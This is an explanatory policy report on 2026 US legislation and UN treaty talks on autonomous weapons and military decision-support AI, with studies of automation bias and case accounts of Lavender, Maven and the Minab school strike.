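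The 2026 act contained a similar mixture. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen provisions on AI in it, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The act also required a standard framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses, and a committee of senior officials to make policy for more advanced AI.

### The House text and decision support

The House committee's bill, H.R. 8800, is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it explicitly covers software that the directive currently does not. It would order the department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the intended uses are operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommendations to engage.

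| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's text | House committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Pentagon policy | detailed rules in statute | an order to update Pentagon policy |
| Systems covered | autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability", with exemptions | autonomous weapons and AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on force |
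| Senior approval | two under secretaries and the vice chairman | one under secretary or another designee, consulting the vice chairman | Pentagon to set requirements |
| Repeat review | after substantial changes | after three years | Pentagon to set rules for "rapid revalidation" |

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the House measure would be a "big change". He said the Pentagon had used a lot of decision-support AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran and would now need "some kind of governance" for those systems. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. Software may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision.

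In the launcher example, the directive covers the weapon at the end of the sequence. The House text could extend the rules to the agent that nominates the vehicle and the algorithm that ranks the aircraft.

Covering so much software would be difficult because the directive's senior reviews suit a small number of major weapons, not the huge number of agents that staff have deployed on GenAI.mil. If even a small share of those agents came to influence decisions on force, senior officials could not examine each one. The House text calls for "risk-informed" requirements, which would let the Pentagon reserve its strictest checks for the most dangerous uses. The Pentagon would still have to decide how much influence counts as material. For example, an agent that forecasts fuel supplies is not a targeting tool in the usual sense, but its forecast could determine whether an aircraft can reach the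 launcher.

Testing would also change. Testers can fire a weapon on a range and see what it hits, but the effect of a software recommendation depends on the officer who receives it. A useful test would have to include both the software and its users working under realistic time pressure.

The Senate text may cover some of the same software, since its reviews apply to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that is not exempt. Read literally, that phrase includes a target-ranking agent. The House wording identifies the relevant systems better, but it would let the Pentagon write the detailed rules and later loosen them, which a statute is supposed to prevent. The strongest version would combine the House's coverage with the Senate's fixed duties.

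### What the related bills add

Most of the Senate language came from a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defence, introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the base text, which suggests that such limits have support in both parties.

The text also draws heavily on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep lethal force under human authority. With the Republican Tom Cotton, Kelly also added a study of whether AI is eroding essential military skills, which matters for human control because people who can no longer identify a target without the software are poorly placed to overrule it.

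Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate bills in the Senate. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. The committee's text refers to "long-standing frameworks" that protect privacy and civil liberties. This would not satisfy Amodei, because he objected to what existing law already allows.

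In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the attempts to regulate but argue that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. The Senate provisions on reviews support that criticism, because they require a weapon's design to account for risks to people who are not targets but set no maximum level of expected harm or error.

### Nuclear launch

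The most widely supported limit concerns nuclear weapons. The Senate text would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no means of verification.

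Agreement is easier to reach on nuclear weapons than on drones. Few people argue for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, whereas commanders may want a drone to finish an attack after losing contact with its operator. An error in a nuclear launch could kill millions, and a decision this rare does not require the speed needed to defend against hundreds of incoming missiles.

A ban on AI making the decision would still allow it to shape what the decision-maker sees. A model might mistake a test launch for an attack, or rank the president's options in a way that makes one seem unavoidable. If the president then gave the order, it would not break the ban, because a person made the decision. Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would go further by banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, a provision the Senate committee left out. Her bill would still not cover early warning,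 where a false alarm could do the most damage.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which it said was a product of the House-passed bill and the committee's own version. Both chambers still had to pass the text, and the president had to sign it.

The committee's announcement did not list the AI provisions that the negotiators kept, so the human-judgment rules, the coverage of decision support and the nuclear ban are best treated as each side's opening positions. An incident-reporting system was probably easier to agree on, since both sides had proposed one.

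The research title of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), retains requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels. It no longer includes a pilot programme on proving that a human authorised a consequential action. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had placed the programme in that title, and negotiators may have moved it elsewhere. Such technology could help investigators establish who approved a strike, but not how carefully that person considered it.

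The bill's size also weakens the argument about a public vote. The negotiated text has nine divisions, including legislation on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Members who thought its limits on autonomous weapons were too weak or too strict would have to decide whether to vote against the whole package for that reason.

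## International rules on autonomous weapons

An American statute would bind only American forces, so the government could still object that it would help rivals. A treaty could bind those rivals too, and states have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Most of the CCW's 128 parties want to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 they secured only two more years of work on a text that may never become law.

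### Why many states want new rules

The best-known advocates of a treaty are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the states that support one. They accept that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. But Jurist, a legal news service, reported that most governments at the November conference thought the law was not designed for automated targeting.

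Part of the case rests on distinction, the duty to tell fighters from civilians. Software may recognise a missile launcher by its shape, but a person's status can depend on behaviour that sensors detect poorly. A surrendering soldier is protected, and a farmer with a rifle may not be a fighter.

Proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, is even harder to automate. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and both can change after launch. If a school bus stopped beside a targeted launcher, a commander would have to weigh the attack again, but a drone with no communications link could only apply a rule it had been given in advance.

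The accountability argument is about who is responsible for a mistake. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If an autonomous drone killed civilians through an error nobody had foreseen, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer might all be not guilty of any crime. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes draft treaty language under which responsibility cannot pass to a machine. That language would stop a commander from blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which person is to blame. A human crew that fires by honest mistake may also not be criminally liable, so autonomy widens an existing gap in accountability.

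The argument from dignity applies even if autonomous weapons make no mistakes, because software that selects a person matches sensor data to a profile without understanding what it means to kill someone. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states "to reject the automation of killing".

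Critics of the dignity argument can reply that artillery has always killed people the gunners never saw. Advocates may answer that a gunner at least chose the place and time, but so does a commander who sends a drone to a trench full of enemy soldiers. The argument is therefore most persuasive when software selects individual people as targets, and less so when it targets vehicles.

### Bans for some weapons, limits for the rest

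Most advocates want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC wants to ban any system whose users cannot adequately predict its behaviour and effects, and any system "designed or used to target humans directly", in the words of a working paper it presented in August (ICRC, 2026).

The ICRC would allow the remaining weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. Humanitarian law also lets forces attack an ordinary building if the enemy is using it for military purposes. Recognising such use requires knowledge of the situation, so under the ICRC's rule a person would have to decide whether to attack the building.

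At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Egyptian group Maat for Peace asked for limits on the "timeframes, geographic scope, and target type" of autonomous weapons, and for humans to be able to intervene immediately and disable the weapon. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

Under these rules, US forces could still send an autonomous drone after a mobile launcher if they confined it to a marked area for two hours and an operator could call it off. The launcher's crew might die, but the drone would be targeting the vehicle. The Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would break the rules because a petrol station is not military by nature and because the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have recalled it.

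The supervision rule conflicts with the military case for autonomy under jamming, which is that a drone can continue its attack after losing its link to the operator. If a person must always be able to intervene, that drone would have to break off. Negotiators could instead accept limits fixed before launch, such as a small area and a short time, but then nobody could stop a jammed drone if a school bus entered the area.

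### The case against binding rules

In September, Russia's delegate argued against a treaty, saying that humanitarian law is "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of control.

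Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but procedural duties differ between states. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions explicitly requires its parties to review new weapons. Turkey pointed out that it has not joined that protocol. The United States has not joined either, although its own policy requires such reviews. A new protocol on autonomous weapons could give all its parties the same duties.

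A second objection is that states can't regulate what they haven't defined. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that international discussions used no single accepted definition, though the CCW's expert group had provisionally agreed on one in November 2024. The group adopted a fuller version by consensus in September 2026. This weakens the objection, but the text is only a "working characterization", and states disagree about its scope.

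Opponents also argue that autonomy may spare civilians. Russia claimed "big advantages" in reducing harm, and in principle a drone that tracks its target until the last second could abort if a bus appeared. This argument is stronger against a total ban than against the two-tier proposal, which would still allow accurate weapons aimed at military vehicles. Russia was also poorly placed to make this argument, because the New York Times had published its account of the petrol station attack about two weeks earlier.

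Opponents of a ban object that it would bind only those who comply, and others share this concern. Singapore told the September meeting that it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the most capable states stayed out. A country that faces drones like those in Zaporizhzhia could be at a serious disadvantage if it gave up such weapons and its enemy did not. A treaty without the main producers might still influence its members' exports and their allies' conduct, but it would not protect members from an enemy that had refused to sign.

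### Where the main military powers stand

In September the United States was more supportive than its reputation as an opponent suggests. Its delegate praised the expert group's "tremendous progress" on human control and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and specialist subgroups. The US wanted to clarify how existing law applies and have states voluntarily share information about their practice. Jurist reports that in November it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Its requests for more expert work are reasonable on technical grounds, but they would also have delayed any binding rule.

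Other states were harder to place in either camp:

- **China** supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but gave them a list of features that included having no way to be stopped once started. If a weapon had to have every feature on the list, an off switch would be enough to avoid the ban.
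- **India** wanted the group to go on deliberating and to compare how states apply the agreed principles. It warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and said that countries "inhabit different security realities".
- **Israel** said that the expert group's report did not prejudge what kind of instrument might follow, and that it was ready to continue discussions in the CCW.
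- **Turkey** opposed a binding treaty outright. It said that references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase.
- **Ukraine** did not speak in the September debate on these weapons. In its account of the Guardian's reporting on the November conference, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) groups Ukraine with the European and NATO states, and not with the seven countries that led the push for a treaty within a year.

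### What the experts agreed on human control

A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, prepares the CCW's decisions. Between 2024 and 2026 the group met for 30 days to work on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so it could agree on the content of a possible treaty without agreeing that there should be one.

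The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should not make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and should keep existing ones only in the small numbers needed for training and countermeasures.

The term "context-appropriate" did not specify when a person has to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a consultation in which the chair asked whether someone must oversee the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target, or could exercise control beforehand. The answer matters when a commander marks out an area, names a type of target and then loses contact with the drone, because the commander can only have exercised control beforehand.

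The final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, requires "control and human judgment". According to Italy, people may exercise these "directly or indirectly", so decisions made before launch could count. Cuba regretted that the text did not require control to be meaningful. The standard is probably closer to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" than to the meaningful human control that campaigners want.

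The report treats human control as a means of complying with the law, so, like the US government's legal argument, it gives little reason to keep a person involved if a machine could comply by itself. Supporters of meaningful human control would usually want a person to decide even then. A legal standard would have to specify whether a person must decide in such cases before anyone could apply it to a highly reliable weapon.

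The report lost several safeguards in the final week, which Austria blamed on last-minute changes by "a few delegations". Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted the removal of requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that people be able to trace how they were used. Norway wanted a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland wanted new legal reviews after modifications, but the final text included neither. These omissions are especially serious for AI, because an update can change how a weapon behaves without altering anything an inspector would see.

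Supporters of a treaty still thought the text was good enough to start from. The ICRC called the lack of specific guidance "a missed opportunity" but wanted states to settle the missing points in negotiations.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the next morning, had to decide what to do with the report. Many states supported a treaty, although the available counts measure different things. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate from the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March, after a group of African states joined. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had put the number of supporters at 98, which Jurist describes as states "supporting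 or open to" negotiating binding rules.

The seven leading states wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, instead proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a proposal fails if even one party objects, however many support it. A state can therefore wear down a text by objecting to one word at a time, while its supporters make concessions to avoid ending with nothing. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

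- **Early in the week:** a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- **Thursday evening:** the main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- **Friday afternoon:** a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant.
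- **Saturday, about 2 a.m.:** states considered a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a binding treaty.
- **Saturday, about 3.30 a.m.:** "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, and some of this account comes from conversations in the corridors. Delegates there said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. Løvold's account of the outcome is consistent with those of other news outlets. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, also describes a majority for a binding agreement and reluctance from the US and Russia.

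Under the final document, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and recommend at the end whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States then have to decide, again by consensus, so Russia or the US could still block a treaty after two years of drafting. The mandate doesn't require the instrument to ban or restrict anything.

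Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". It is some progress, since the experts have gone from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one. But the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the new wording gives a reluctant state no reason to concede more in 2028 than it did in 2026. The CCW's record is not encouraging either. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but that deals mainly with clearing up after the fighting.

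### Routes outside the CCW

Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026. States that want one sooner than the CCW can deliver may turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. On 29 October, 163 countries in one of its committees voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote shows broad concern, but not that all 163 would sign a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the Assembly's resolution the year before had asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", a request that a cautious government could support.

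The UN General Assembly can set up a conference that adopts a treaty by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Willing states can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That ban did much to discredit the mines even though the US, Russia and China stayed out. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left it because of the threat from Russia, and similar fears could weaken a ban on autonomous weapons.

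Supporters therefore have to choose between a strict treaty without the leading military powers and a looser one that might include them. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between several forums. Splitting them would do serious harm if the CCW were close to agreement. After November, states other than the US and Russia risk less by trying another forum.

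Governments have also made promises that are not legally binding. In 2023 the US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing, trained users and a way to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. Such a declaration is quicker to agree on than a treaty and easier to update, but a government can ignore it without breaking the law.

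The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and the Spanish city of A Coruña in 2026. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and have produced voluntary principles. China endorsed the first summit's statement but not the second's, and neither China nor the US endorsed the third's.

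### Would a treaty cover agents that recommend targets?

The declaration and the summits cover military AI in general, including decision support, while the CCW talks cover only "lethal autonomous weapon systems". The September report characterises such a system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

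An agent that drafts a target list for an officer doesn't seem to count as an autonomous weapon, because the officer intervenes before anything is fired and the UN's explainer separately describes AI that assists a human operator. On this reading, the treaty would not cover such an agent, and neither does Directive 3000.09.

The wording also supports a broader reading. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the final text does not. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari, describes a network in which a sensor captures data, an analytical engine processes it and a weapon uses the result. Together, these parts could count as an autonomous weapon, even though the engine alone is not a weapon. Sari thinks such components might then require a legal review, but it is unclear whether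 states intended this.

The test also concerns what a system can do. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that neither a system's purpose nor its main function matters. If targeting software has a setting that lets it fire without approval, the weapon and software together are capable of autonomous attack, so they might be covered even while the military keeps that setting off. A system whose software could not fire without a person would probably not be covered.

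The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition only if the attackers themselves have selected a particular group of targets. Naming a category of targets is not enough. This is nearly the same standard as in Directive 3000.09.

The treaty text therefore probably covers an agent that is connected to a weapon and can trigger it, but not one that only advises. Stop Killer Robots has argued for a broad scope, but the US House committee's bill, which refers to AI that "materially influences" decisions on force, describes advisory agents better than anything the CCW experts agreed on.

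### Verifying rules about software

Arms inspectors can count missiles or look for chemical weapons, but whether a weapon is autonomous may depend on a software setting or update. Two identical drones could run different software, with only one needing human approval to attack. An owner could also install the autonomous version hours after a drone passed inspection.

Reading the code would not solve this problem, because a neural network's code and numerical weights don't reveal how it will behave in every situation. States are also unlikely to allow it. Turkey said for the record that the experts' report should not require it to share "source code or training data sets". Governments have good reason to refuse, because an enemy that knew how a weapon recognised its targets could learn to deceive it.

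Physical features offer more evidence. A drone with no antenna for contact with an operator can't have a human on the loop after launch, whatever its software does. Ukrainian investigators could draw conclusions from the wreckage of Russian drones in this way, helped by an unencrypted minicomputer. Such evidence only appears after an attack, and a state could defeat much of it by encrypting the computer or fitting an antenna that nobody used.

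Records could show whether a person approved a strike. States might require each system to keep a tamper-evident log and let investigators examine it after a suspected violation, without seeing the rest of the software. The log would have to be complete and genuine, and a state that had broken the rules would have a strong reason to withhold it. The September report doesn't require even the traceability this scheme would depend on.

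A treaty built around limits on targets, time and place would be easier to enforce than one that relied mainly on a general duty of human control, because outsiders could check compliance more easily. They could often establish that a drone had attacked people or a petrol station, flown for six hours, or struck far outside any plausible target area. They would find it much harder to tell whether a person had exercised judgment before launch. The voluntary exchanges that the US and India proposed could help states understand one another's procedures, but each government would choose what to disclose.

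## Does human approval amount to human control?

Many of the relevant rules and contract terms treat an agent's work as assistance rather than delegation if a person approves it. An agent that drafts a target list falls outside Directive 3000.09, Anthropic's two exceptions and probably the CCW text, because an officer decides before anything fires. If the officer nearly always agrees with the agent, these rules permit much more delegation than they appear to.

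### What an approver needs

An officer who approves a strike on the mobile launcher has real control only if they would probably have rejected a wrong recommendation. The officer needs time to check it, perhaps a few minutes for a vehicle in an open field and hours for a building in a town. They also need information from a source other than the system that made the recommendation. If the agent and the officer's screen both draw on a database that lists a clinic as a barracks, the officer won't see any discrepancy. The officer also has to understand the system well enough to know where it tends to fail. For example, it might confuse fuel tankers with launchers in poor light.

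Spotting the mistake doesn't help if the officer can't act on it. A captain may lack the authority to remove a target from a list that a general has already endorsed. Even an officer with that authority may expect to be blamed for using it. If the launcher later fires on US troops, investigators will ask who turned down the strike, whereas an officer who approved a bad recommendation can point to the software. The Senate bill would address part of this problem by protecting operators who report doubts about a weapon.

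Putting a human in the loop does not guarantee any of these conditions. A force can require human approval for every strike and still give reviewers only 20 seconds to decide, one database to check and a quota to meet.

### Experiments with AI advice

An approver can err by trusting a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject output that deserves trust.

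In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's by comparing features such as the wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

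Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How much they relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. In the researchers' model, the chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn its limits as they learn more. But a switch could be a good or bad decision, so these figures measure reliance on the AI, not how often it misled people.

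A later experiment came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets training as officers at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

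The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages understate the problem, because about half of the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3 percent of decisions and civilians in 18.2 percent.

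The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This gives some support to the idea that training can make approval more meaningful, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference, since the cadets already knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the civilians.

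By the study's measure, distrust was far more common than overtrust. The study classed 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians' as rejections of correct advice. The advice was correct in only half the rounds, so these figures, taken literally, would mean that participants rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes many people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

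Excessive distrust of automated systems has nonetheless killed people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A high refusal rate is therefore a sign of control only if the reviewers are refusing the right things.

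The cadets' results may make a real approval process look better than it is. Participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, while an officer using a targeting system may see the recommendation first and have no earlier judgment to compare it with. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better targeting agent might therefore get less scrutiny, making its rare mistakes harder to catch.

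The experiment also could not measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm and the person assumes that all is well. This kind of error matters a great deal for targeting, because a database that omits a school looks the same as a database for a place without one.

Neither experiment used a language model, which can attach fluent reasons to its recommendations. Other research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs push users to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. If so, a well-written target nomination might make an officer more confident without better grounds for that confidence.

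### How many mistakes a review can remove

Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a person must approve every strike. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong targets and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the right ones, they reject 30 wrong targets and 45 right ones, and approve the other 925. They still approve 70 of the 100 wrong targets, so 7.6 percent of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review.

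How much review reduces the share of wrong recommendations depends on how well reviewers tell wrong ones from right ones. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, and reviewers reject a share *c* of the wrong ones and *r* of the right ones, the wrong share of the approved list is *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]. When *c* and *r* are equal, this equals *e*. For example, if 10 percent of the recommendations were wrong and reviewers rejected half of them all at random, the approved list would still be 10 percent wrong.

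More time should help reviewers tell the two apart. The rates in this table are invented, but the arithmetic follows from them:

| Time per recommendation | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Approved | Wrong among those approved | Total reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10% | 2% | 972 | 90 (9.3%) | 6 hours |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 5% | 925 | 70 (7.6%) | 33 hours |
| 20 minutes | 80% | 3% | 893 | 20 (2.2%) | 333 hours |
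| 20 minutes, with half the errors hidden in a shared database | 40% | 3% | 933 | 60 (6.4%) | 333 hours |

In the last case, 50 of the 100 errors come from a database that the reviewers also rely on. The reviewers catch none of those errors and 80 percent of the other 50. Ten times as much work lowers the error rate only from 7.6 to 6.4 percent, so beyond a certain point, checking a second source of information helps more than spending longer on the first.

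Review also takes a lot of staff time. To give 1,000 targets 20 minutes each within a day, a force would need about 14 people reviewing around the clock. If all of the roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' Maven exercises did nothing but review for an eight-hour shift, they would have just under ten minutes per target. When a force uses AI to cut its staff and multiply its targets, both changes reduce the time available for each review.

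There is less time pressure with fixed targets, because planners can check a building months before a war and again shortly before the strike. A mobile launcher, however, may drive away before the officer finishes reviewing the information.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claim that approval had become a formality concerns Israel's army. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to a militant group. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

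The army denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

In a footnote based on later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues also judge it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected Israel's rules of engagement, specifically how much certainty its commanders required. Nobody outside the army has the records that would show how long the reviews took.

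A person approved the targets in both accounts, but the accounts imply different remedies. If officers had only 20 seconds for each review, more time and better information might have saved lives. If commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, a conscientious officer with hours to review the same doubtful target could still have approved it because it met the threshold for evidence. In that case, control would have rested with whoever set the threshold.

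### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran put many more targets through a similar process. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes human officers as "supposedly" reviewing every target before a strike order, and reports that analysts feared the officers had less and less time to do so. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to choose targets and said that humans gave the approval. The Pentagon has not published how long officers spent on each target or how many recommendations they rejected.

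The Decoder, a technology news site, and other outlets reported that Claude was used within Maven during the war, which began the day after President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Claude was only one part of Maven, so its use there does not establish that it played a role in the decision to hit any particular target. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

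The US had linked Maven to individual strikes once before. In early 2024 the technology chief of its Middle East command said that computer vision had helped to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that the Pentagon later admitted to one civilian death in those strikes. Airwars believes the victim was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. In its admission, the Pentagon did not say whether the software had picked out the place where the civilian died or what the reviewing officer saw.

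### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Early reports gave higher totals, up to about 175.

By 11 March, American investigators' preliminary view was that the United States was responsible for the strike and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake, according to officials cited by The New York Times (2026). President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). A UN mission has since found grounds to believe that the strike was a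 war crime.

The report of the formal investigation was still unpublished in early December, a month after the midterm elections on 3 November. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, said the report had been nearly finished for months. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September.

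In their account, the Minab school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, and US databases still listed the site as a military facility. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the base. Some American analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main database that planners used for targeting. The Decoder describes an analyst's note that identified the site as a school but never reached that database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, did not directly address the reported flaws and defended its analysts' work as thorough.

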